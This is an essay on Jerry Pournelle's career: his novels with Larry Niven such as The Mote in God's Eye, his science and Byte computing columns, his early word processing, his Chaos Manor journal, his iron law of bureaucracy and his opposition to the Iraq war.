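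The plot depends on two inventions. The Alderson Drive moves a ship instantly between stars, but only from certain points and along certain routes, so a fleet can guard a solar system by watching those points. The Langston Field is a shield that absorbs energy. In the year 3017, an alien craft driven by a light sail reaches human space after crossing 35 light-years without either device. A navy captain intercepts it and accidentally kills the pilot. The Empire then sends two warships to the craft's home star, the Mote. One carries scientists to make contact, and the other has orders to destroy the first if the aliens might otherwise learn how the Drive and the Field work.

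The aliens, whom the humans call Moties, have two delicate right arms for fine work and one huge left arm for lifting. They have evolved into separate types, including Masters, Engineers and Mediators, who negotiate. They seem friendly, but they are hiding that almost every Motie must become pregnant at intervals or die. Their population therefore always outgrows their resources, and for hundreds of thousands of years each civilisation has ended in war. The Moties stock museums so that the survivors of each collapse can rebuild, and they regard anyone who hopes to break the cycle as insane.

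The Moties have invented the Alderson Drive many times. But the only route out of their system ends inside the outer layers of a red supergiant star, where ships without a Langston Field burn up, and since no ship ever returns, the Moties don't know why. If the humans gave them the Field, or colonies, their growing population would sooner or later spread into human worlds. The Empire prepares to disarm or exterminate them until a Motie Mediator suggests blockading the exit instead.

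The novel is better than an ordinary invasion story because the Moties aren't wicked. They understand their position and can't change it, and the humans who fear them are right to do so. Theodore Sturgeon, reviewing the novel in *Galaxy* magazine, praised it highly but doubted that such gifted engineers would never have altered their own biology to slow their breeding. His doubt was reasonable, since human researchers in the sequel, *The Gripping Hand* (1993), find a possible biological solution within a generation.

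The novel's best-known prediction is the pocket computer. Everyone important carries one and writes on its face, and it exchanges data with the ship's main computer. Pournelle told Dern that it served as memory, calendar and communication device, and he compared it to an iPhone. He credited the idea to what he had learned on Project 75. He thought it might be the first pocket computer in fiction, but allowed that others had probably done it too. People in Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958) already carry pocket computers, though they use them for arithmetic. By the mid-1970s Pournelle was listing "pocket computers" among the existing comforts of civilisation, presumably meaning the new programmable calculators. *Mote* was more original in making the device personal, connected and so ordinary that nobody remarks on it.

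### "A Step Farther Out"

The Moties are trapped in the kind of closed world that *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described. This study, by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, used a computer model of population, food, industry, pollution and resources. In the model's standard run, growth continued until population crashed. Pournelle spent much of the 1970s arguing that human beings, unlike Moties, could escape such limits.

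He made the case in "A Step Farther Out", his science column for *Galaxy*. He had wanted a column because readers forget who wrote a story but remember a columnist, and *Galaxy* had lacked a science writer since Willy Ley died in 1969. His first editor kept demanding rewrites. The next, Jim Baen, discussed each subject with him by phone for a couple of hours, and Pournelle often understood it only after explaining it to Baen.

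In *Survival with Style*, Pournelle objected that a model can give back only what its makers put in, and that these makers had treated the Earth as a closed system. He also thought zero growth would condemn developing countries to permanent poverty. He tried to show that hunger, pollution and overpopulation were shortages of energy. His estimate for food is typical. About 2 calories of sunlight per minute fall on each square centimetre at the top of the atmosphere. If a tenth gets through, the sun shines for five hours a day, and crops turn 1 per cent of it into food, each square centimetre yields 2 × 0.1 × 300 × 0.01 = 0.6 calories a day. A hard-working person needs 7 million of these small calories a day, so a plot about 35 metres square, or roughly a quarter of an acre, will feed one person.

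Pournelle admitted that the calculation was unfair. He assumed too little sunlight and too much appetite, but also an efficient crop growing every day of the year. A quarter of an acre is still a sensible rough figure. He also had to assume plentiful energy, which is a harder problem. He conceded that fusion might never work and offered ocean thermal power as an alternative. Warm surface water boils a fluid such as ammonia, the vapour drives a turbine, and cold deep water condenses it. He said correctly that this needed no breakthroughs, but with a temperature difference of 50°F even a perfect engine could convert only about 9 per cent of the heat into work. A plant must pump enormous amounts of water for modest output, and engineers have built only small ones.

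He argued that only wealth reliably slows population growth, because birth rates fall as countries get richer. That trend was real and it continued, but "only" was too strong, because Bangladesh's birth rate fell steeply while the country was still poor.

*A Blueprint for Survival*, a column from early 1976, extends the argument to space. Pournelle backed a plan by the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill for colonies of 10,000 to 50,000 people, built mostly from lunar ore and paid for by selling solar power to Earth. O'Neill put the cost at between $31 billion and $185 billion. Pournelle distrusted these figures because of his own law that "everything takes longer and costs more", and worked out a worst case of $1 trillion. Over 25 years, that came to about $200 a year for each American, which he thought worth paying. He said people could be living in a colony by 1990. But the plan first required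 a Moon base, a space station and a cheap Space Shuttle, and the Shuttle proved very expensive.

At the end of the same column, he suggested that if the benefits to mankind couldn't justify space operations, "perhaps we can sell them as defense systems". He wrote this seven years before Reagan's speech, and it is better evidence for Spinrad's later accusation than anything Spinrad quoted from the 1980s. It shows that Pournelle had thought of missile defence as a way to pay for space travel long before the Council existed. It doesn't prove that the defence argument was a pretence, since a few lines earlier he called defensive weapons the ideal way to run an arms race.

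### The bestsellers and their computers

*Lucifer's Hammer* (1977) is a disaster novel that makes his case for technology. A comet hits the Earth, and survivors in California must decide whether to risk their lives defending a nuclear power station against an army of cannibals. Obsidian Rook calls it "a fine pro-nuclear novel" and recalls that some readers objected to the heroes' use of poison gas. The novel reportedly reached number two on the New York Times best-seller list.

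*Footfall* (1985) reached number one in 1986. Its invaders, who look like baby elephants with branching trunks, took their technology from the records of an extinct species and have invented little themselves. They bombard the Earth from orbit with guided projectiles much like those of Project Thor. The American government seeks advice from a team of science-fiction writers, one of them plainly based on Heinlein, in an arrangement that resembles the Council's meetings at Niven's house.

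These books made both men rich by the standards of the field. Martin puts them among the first science-fiction writers to get six-figure advances, when most were still getting four-figure ones. Pournelle never won a Hugo, and he liked to say that money was a better substitute for Hugos than Hugos were for money.

In two of the later novels, characters use computers through implants in their heads instead of carrying them in their pockets. *Oath of Fealty* (1981), also written with Niven, takes place in Todos Santos, a private city in a single enormous building in Los Angeles. A few senior managers have implants that let them question its central computer, MILLIE, and talk to one another silently. Guards watch the residents through cameras, and most residents accept this as the price of safety. Everybody in *Mote* has a pocket computer, but in Todos Santos the managers have a much better machine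 than the residents they govern. Niven and Pournelle mostly side with the managers.

*Starswarm* (1998), which Pournelle wrote alone for younger readers, is gentler. Its hero, Kip, is an orphan on a distant planet who has heard a voice in his head for as long as he can remember. The voice is Gwen, an artificial intelligence his mother created, who speaks to him through an implanted chip. Gwen teaches and protects him, but withholds facts about his family until she judges him ready.

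### The writers' association and the anthologies

Pournelle became president of the Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) in 1973, two years after his first science-fiction story appeared. Martin calls it a thankless job. After his term, Pournelle stayed on as an adviser and sat on the Grievance Committee, which takes up members' disputes with publishers. Martin needed the committee once, in the early 1980s, and Pournelle represented him at a meeting with the publisher during a convention. Pournelle "went through the publisher's people like a buzzsaw", and Martin got everything he had asked for. Martin, a liberal who disagreed with Pournelle's politics, admits that he could be loud and acrimonious and was an unpleasant opponent.

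Pournelle also edited anthologies, most of them with John F. Carr. Locus lists four long series, including *There Will Be War* (1983–1990). Its first volume included a battle scene cut from the opening of *The Mote in God's Eye*. Two more of his novels appeared in 2020, after his death: *Starborn and Godsons*, with Niven and Steven Barnes, and *Mamelukes*, which his son Phillip and the novelist David Weber helped complete.

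## The Byte column and the Chaos Manor website

Pournelle bought a computer in 1977 because he had the chance to turn some of his short stories into two novels and wanted to reuse the old text without retyping it. According to Kirkus Reviews, he paid Tony Pietsch, a California engineer, $12,000 to build the best machine he could. It had a Z-80 processor and, by Pournelle's account, 64 kilobytes of memory. It ran Electric Pencil, the first word-processing program for home computers, which had come out the year before. Pournelle named the machine Ezekiel, or Zeke for short.

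Pournelle was a sloppy typist who had relied on correction fluid and tape, so switching to a computer helped him a lot. He revised a screenplay in an afternoon, wrote a 15,000-word story in three days, and estimated that he was writing twice as fast as usual. "Boy, has this thing made it easier to write science fiction," he wrote in a computing magazine in 1979, as later quoted in Terp, the University of Maryland's magazine. Niven had Pietsch build two copies of the machine, one for himself and one for his wife, so he would always have a spare.

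### Was he the first?

Pournelle made his claim most forcefully around New Year 2012, after the New York Times ran an article on Matthew Kirschenbaum, a Maryland professor researching the literary history of word processing. In *Early Days of word processing*, Pournelle complained that Kirschenbaum seemed to have done no homework, and said that he himself had written the first science-fiction novel on a computer. History News Network's *Who Word-Processed First?* describes his claim as covering perhaps any kind of novel.

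Kirschenbaum's book *Track Changes* (2016) gives Pournelle a prominent place, but who first wrote a novel on a word processor depends on what counts as one. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Rise of the Machines*, Kirschenbaum considers Len Deighton's *Bomber* (1970) the first. Deighton used a 200-pound typewriter that recorded text on magnetic tape and had no screen. A few years later, the novelist John Hersey revised a book on a mainframe at Yale, which had screens but belonged to the university. Pournelle may have been the first to write a novel with the setup most writers use now, a keyboard and screen on the author's own desk. In *How to Write a History of Writing Software*, Kirschenbaum told Meyer that nobody can be certain, but he named Pournelle as a notable candidate.

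"Spirals", a story Pournelle wrote with Niven, is the best-supported candidate for his first computer-written work. Kirschenbaum thinks it may be the first fiction composed entirely on a word processor, a claim Kirkus Reviews rightly calls speculative. "Spirals" isn't a book, though, and in his 2012 post Pournelle doesn't say which novel he first wrote on a computer or when he wrote it. He mentions *Oath of Fealty*, but he still owed his publisher two chapters of it in late 1980.

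Pournelle's first *Byte* column, in July 1980, is better evidence. In it he said that he had already written five or six books on his computer, Zeke. He said this long before anyone was arguing over who was first, and it puts him among the very first novelists to write on a computer. The Smithsonian's display of Zeke is weaker evidence. Pournelle said the museum wanted it as the first computer used to write a science-fiction novel, but the museum may have taken his word for that.

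A sceptic on ClassicCmp, a mailing list for collectors of old computers, granted that Pournelle was an early adopter but said he was first only if the question is narrowed to published bestsellers. This is too harsh, because Pournelle composed at his own screen and Deighton did not. But an earlier novelist who worked the same way and talked about it less could easily have escaped notice, since a printed book looks the same however its author typed it. The evidence therefore supports calling Pournelle only the first known novelist to work this way.

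Pournelle had a stronger case in a published debate with Barry Longyear, another science-fiction writer, over whether authors should buy a dedicated word processor or a general-purpose computer. Longyear had bought a Wang that did only word processing. Pournelle argued for the general-purpose computer, which drove dedicated word processors out of the market within about a decade.

### The User's Column

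*Byte* was a magazine for people who built and programmed small computers, and by its own later account Pournelle was virtually its only writer who merely used them. The first instalment of his column, "The User's Column", is in the July 1980 issue, although InformationWeek dates the column from 1979 and Cobb (2009), in notes to a podcast interview, dates it from 1982. The 1979 date probably comes from articles about writing with computers that Pournelle remembered publishing that year. The second column followed in December 1980. *Byte* later made the column monthly, and in June 1984 renamed it "Computing at Chaos Manor", after his name for his house.

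In the first instalment, printed in Byte (1980), a "mad friend" complains that too many computer reviews read like rewrites of the manufacturer's specifications. Pournelle therefore resolved to discuss, with rare exceptions, only what he had installed and used at home, where the users ranged from his nine-year-old son to himself. This let him describe what products were like to use, which specifications didn't cover. He warned readers that it also limited him to products that ran on his machines and that he had some use for.

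That first column was mainly about moving text between the household's two computers. Pournelle wanted his assistants to prepare text on the second, a Radio Shack TRS-80, and transfer it to Zeke. But Zeke ran CP/M, then the standard operating system for small business computers, and stored files on 8-inch disks, while the TRS-80 had a different operating system and used 5-inch disks. Pournelle had begun writing a program to send files over a cable when George Gardner of Omikron, a small company in Berkeley, told him that a TRS-80 could run CP/M.

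The mad friend had good reason to say this was impossible. CP/M needs to write to the lowest addresses in memory, and in a TRS-80 those addresses hold the BASIC programming language, stored on chips that a program cannot overwrite. Omikron solved the problem with a circuit board called the Mapper. The owner plugged the board into the processor's socket and put the processor into a socket on the board. When the user chose CP/M at start-up, the board hid the BASIC chips from the processor and moved the screen's memory to a high address. The computer still worked as before if the user chose the normal system. A second board let the machine use 8-inch disks as well.

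Pournelle installed both boards and ran the first for several weeks. He tried several versions of BASIC, a Fortran compiler, a database and the game *Adventure*, all of which worked. His secretary typed on the TRS-80 and converted her files so that Zeke could read them. One son played a dungeon game under the old system while another waited to play *Adventure* under the new one. The Mappers cost $199 and $99, and a complete system with disk drives and a printer came to about $5,000, well under half the price of Zeke. He judged Omikron's product a real bargain that "for a wonder works just as advertised".

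This was a good test of whether an ordinary household could use the boards, but not of their reliability, which could vary widely between machines. Almost every component of Pournelle's own TRS-80 had gone back to the shop for repair, while a neighbour's had run perfectly from the first day. Readers also couldn't judge from the test whether Omikron's product was the best of its kind, because Pournelle hadn't tried the competing system from Parasitic Engineering. A *Byte* editor had to add a note about that system.

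He could be just as blunt about products he liked. He called Vulcan, a database program, "infuriatingly excellent" because it did nearly everything he wanted but came with terrible instructions. Its next publisher renamed it dBASE II, and it became one of the best-selling programs of the 1980s.

### Free equipment and expert help

Critics of the column complained that manufacturers favoured Pournelle with equipment and that he understood little of what they sent him. *Blogging Before it Was Cool* (Smith, 2017), an appreciation in the newsletter Tedium, reprints a parody by the humorist Dave Barry based on the second complaint. In Barry's version, Pournelle tries to connect a printer, and the computer stops working, sometimes along with several others. Experts from all over the world help him get back to roughly where he started, and he then writes several thousand words about it.

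The charge of favouritism has some merit. Vendors sent Pournelle products, and in the Omikron review he doesn't tell readers whether he paid for the boards. An Omikron advertisement for accounting software appears in the middle of the review, though a magazine's sales staff normally place the advertisements. Microsoft later gave him attention an ordinary customer could not expect. By Pournelle's account, Chris Peters, who ran the Word project, asked what it would take for him and Niven to switch to Word, and then made the changes they wanted.

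An earlier case is less clear. In *BASIC, Computer Languages, and Computer Adventures*, his second column, Pournelle (1980) says he told Microsoft's representatives at a computer fair that their BASIC compiler had no command for listing the files on a disk. Two weeks later he received a new version that had one, which he took as a sign that Microsoft listened to its customers. Microsoft may have responded because he was a columnist, but the fair was probably the one in March 1980, before his first column came out.

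Pournelle still criticized Microsoft in the same column. He objected that its contracts required a 9 per cent royalty on every copy sold of a program built with its compiler, and that a two-line program to print "Hello" took up 9 kilobytes. In his first column, he advised readers not to buy Radio Shack's disk drives, although Radio Shack advertised in *Byte*. The fairest criticism is that his experience of customer support was unrepresentative and readers could not correct for it.

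The charge of ignorance is weaker. Pournelle had written his own accounting package, and the second column clearly explains why changing it was slow. The language he had used, CBASIC, needed a compiler to translate the whole program before he could run any of it. If he typed a comma where the compiler required a semicolon, he had to reload the editor, fix the mistake and translate everything again, which could take half an hour. He wanted a language that he could test and correct line by line and then compile for speed. Microsoft's two BASIC products allowed this when used together. A sorting job that took three and a half minutes in CBASIC took under 20 seconds with Microsoft's compiler.

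He was less sure of himself with C, a language from Bell Laboratories that he had only recently begun to learn. He told readers that writing "++i" instead of "i++" in a C loop would make the computer increase the counter before testing it. In the loop he printed, the two forms do the same thing, because the computer changes the counter after each pass either way. A professional programmer would have caught this beginner's mistake, but his account was mostly sound and included a fair warning that his C compiler handled decimal numbers too clumsily for accounting. He also declined to review Pascal, another language, because he hadn't yet got any of the new versions running.

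Pournelle openly depended on experts. One of his "laws" was that people who don't know what they are doing should deal with those who do. His motto for the column was "We do this stuff so you won't have to." Barry thought the columns worked because Pournelle admitted that computer enthusiasts mostly use their machines to mess around.

### One user, one processor

Pournelle's best-known rule about computer design was "One user, one CPU", which he later amended to "at least one CPU". The CPU, or processor, is the chip that carries out a program's instructions. In 1980 a small business could instead have several people share one machine through separate terminals. The issue of *Byte* with his first column advertised a $300 operating system for this purpose. Sharing saved money when processors were expensive, but each user slowed the others down, and one breakdown stopped everybody's work.

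Processors soon became so cheap that the saving hardly mattered. In a 2012 post, Pournelle said the computer he was writing on had four. The rule has held very well for the machine in front of the user, but less well for computing as a whole, since a person who searches the web or stores files online is using distant computers that serve many people at once.

He also campaigned against copy protection, the tricks that publishers used to stop customers from duplicating a program disk, which could also prevent an honest buyer from making a backup or moving the program to a hard disk. In his first column he recommended a utility called Superzap partly because it could defeat the TRS-80's "silly" protection systems. Most publishers of business software gave up protected disks in the later 1980s, but from around 2000 many companies began to require customers to activate software online. Pournelle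 did not think that copying was harmless, though, and in the 2009 interview he discussed the possibility that electronic piracy was killing publishing.

"Silicon is cheaper than iron," Pournelle liked to say, and he correctly predicted that memory with no moving parts would replace the spinning hard disk. He expected the replacement to be bubble memory, which stores data as tiny magnetised spots in a thin film. A changing magnetic field moves the spots past a detector, so the film can stay still, and the data survive when the power goes off. Bubble memory was slow and expensive, and disks improved much faster. In 1987 Pournelle admitted that bubble memory had failed to do what he expected.

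By the time Pournelle died in 2017, flash memory, which stores data as electric charge, had replaced the hard disk in many new laptops. Large data centres still kept most of their data on disks, which cost less for the same capacity. He was right about personal computers, but anyone who had bought bubble memory on his advice would have lost money.

He was also only half right about programming languages. In 1980 he wrote that anyone who wanted a secure career should learn Pascal at once and keep a close eye on Ada, a related language that the US Defense Department supported. Pascal did well on small computers for about a decade, and Ada is still used in military and aviation systems. But C and its descendants became much more important than either.

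In February 2009 Pournelle told Cobb that "The next big step will be to make programming obsolete." According to Cobb's summary, he thought software had not kept up with the power of hardware, but Cobb doesn't explain what would replace programming. Pournelle may have meant machines that could write their own programs, or only software that ordinary people could adapt without learning a programming language. The second reading fits his complaints of 1980, when he told his mad friend that he didn't care about elegance and just wanted to get jobs done quickly.

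### The online journal

*Byte* stopped printing its American edition in 1998. Pournelle kept writing the column for the magazine's website and some of its foreign editions until 2006, when he and *Byte* did not renew their contract. He then moved the column to his own site, Chaos Manor Reviews. In 2011 he returned to a revived Byte.com, but soon left with several colleagues to start aNewDomain, an independent site covering technology and politics.

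His online journal, "The View from Chaos Manor", was a separate project that covered a much wider range of subjects. He wrote in it most days about politics, space, computers and his own health, and he published readers' letters, often with replies, in a companion section called "Mail". He had kept something similar in the 1980s on GEnie, a dial-up service that predated the web.

Pournelle numbered the journal by week, and SurvivalBlog's *Editors’ Quote of the Day* (2017) cites View 408 for the week of April 3–9, 2006. Counting back 407 weeks gives a starting date in the middle of June 1998, which agrees with the usual one.

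Tedium's Smith calls Pournelle perhaps the first blogger. Pournelle found the word "blog" ugly and argued that it didn't fit, because early weblogs were mainly collections of links and his journal was mainly writing. The distinction made sense in 1998 but meant little ten years later, when most blogs looked like his. He was early, but others had kept personal journals on the web since the mid-1990s, and Dave Winer's *Scripting News* had been running since 1997. The claim is also less impressive than it sounds, because Pournelle was doing online what he had done in *Byte* since 1980.

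### The iron law of bureaucracy

The journal's most quoted idea is "Pournelle's iron law of bureaucracy". It divides the members of any bureaucratic organisation into those devoted to the organisation's goals and those devoted to the organisation itself. According to Pournelle, the second group always gains and keeps control, and then writes the rules and decides who gets promoted.

At NASA, he put many of the engineers, launch technicians and scientists in the first group and much of the headquarters staff in the second. For example, an engineer who cares about rockets might spend the day working on them, while a colleague who cares about the agency sits on the committees that set budgets and choose managers. Over the years, the committee members promote people like themselves. In another version, which SurvivalBlog quotes, the two groups are devoted teachers and union representatives who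 protect incompetent teachers. His interest in teachers' unions went back to at least 1970, when he advised opponents of one.

The phrase "in every case" is too strong. Pournelle gives no way to tell which group a person belongs to except by judging motives, and a reader can easily put anyone who reaches the top in the second group, which makes the law true by definition. George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, is a counterexample, since he was an administrator in Washington who was plainly devoted to the agency's goal. In 1963 he ordered engineers to test the Moon rocket with all its stages live from the first flight, although they had wanted to test it a stage at a time. They thought this reckless, but it worked and probably saved the schedule. Pournelle himself had praised Apollo's managers in *The Strategy of Technology*. The law is still useful as a warning about what tends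 to happen as organisations age.

### Against the Iraq war

Pournelle was a Cold War hawk who had signed a 1968 advertisement supporting the Vietnam War, but he opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as he had opposed the Gulf War of 1991. He said that the United States would do better to spend the money on energy technology. His opposition put him at odds with the neoconservatives, who wanted to use American power to change foreign governments. He accepted "paleoconservative", the name for an older and less interventionist school, as a roughly accurate description of himself. He also said that "the egregious Frum" had drummed him out of the conservative movement, referring to David Frum, a former speechwriter for President George W. Bush who had attacked conservative critics of the war.

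The Wall Street Journal reported Pournelle's estimate that the cost of the war so far would have paid for enough nuclear power stations to make the country independent in energy. He had made the same argument in his 1970s columns, but the competing expense was now the war. The argument is incomplete because nuclear stations produce electricity, and the United States imported oil mainly for transport. By the middle of the war's first decade, oil generated about 3 per cent of American electricity or less. New reactors could have replaced imported oil only if the country had also paid for electric vehicles or for plants to make synthetic fuel. This weakens his promise of energy independence, though not his objection to the war, which doesn't depend on the estimate.

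Pournelle kept the journal going through treatment for a brain tumour in 2008 and after a stroke in December 2014 that slowed his typing. He wrote his last post on September 7, 2017, when he had a cold after a convention. In that post he proposed that the United States admit the "Dreamers", immigrants who had arrived illegally as children, after seven years of military service overseas. He ended by telling readers that he felt sick and would write more later, and he died the next day.
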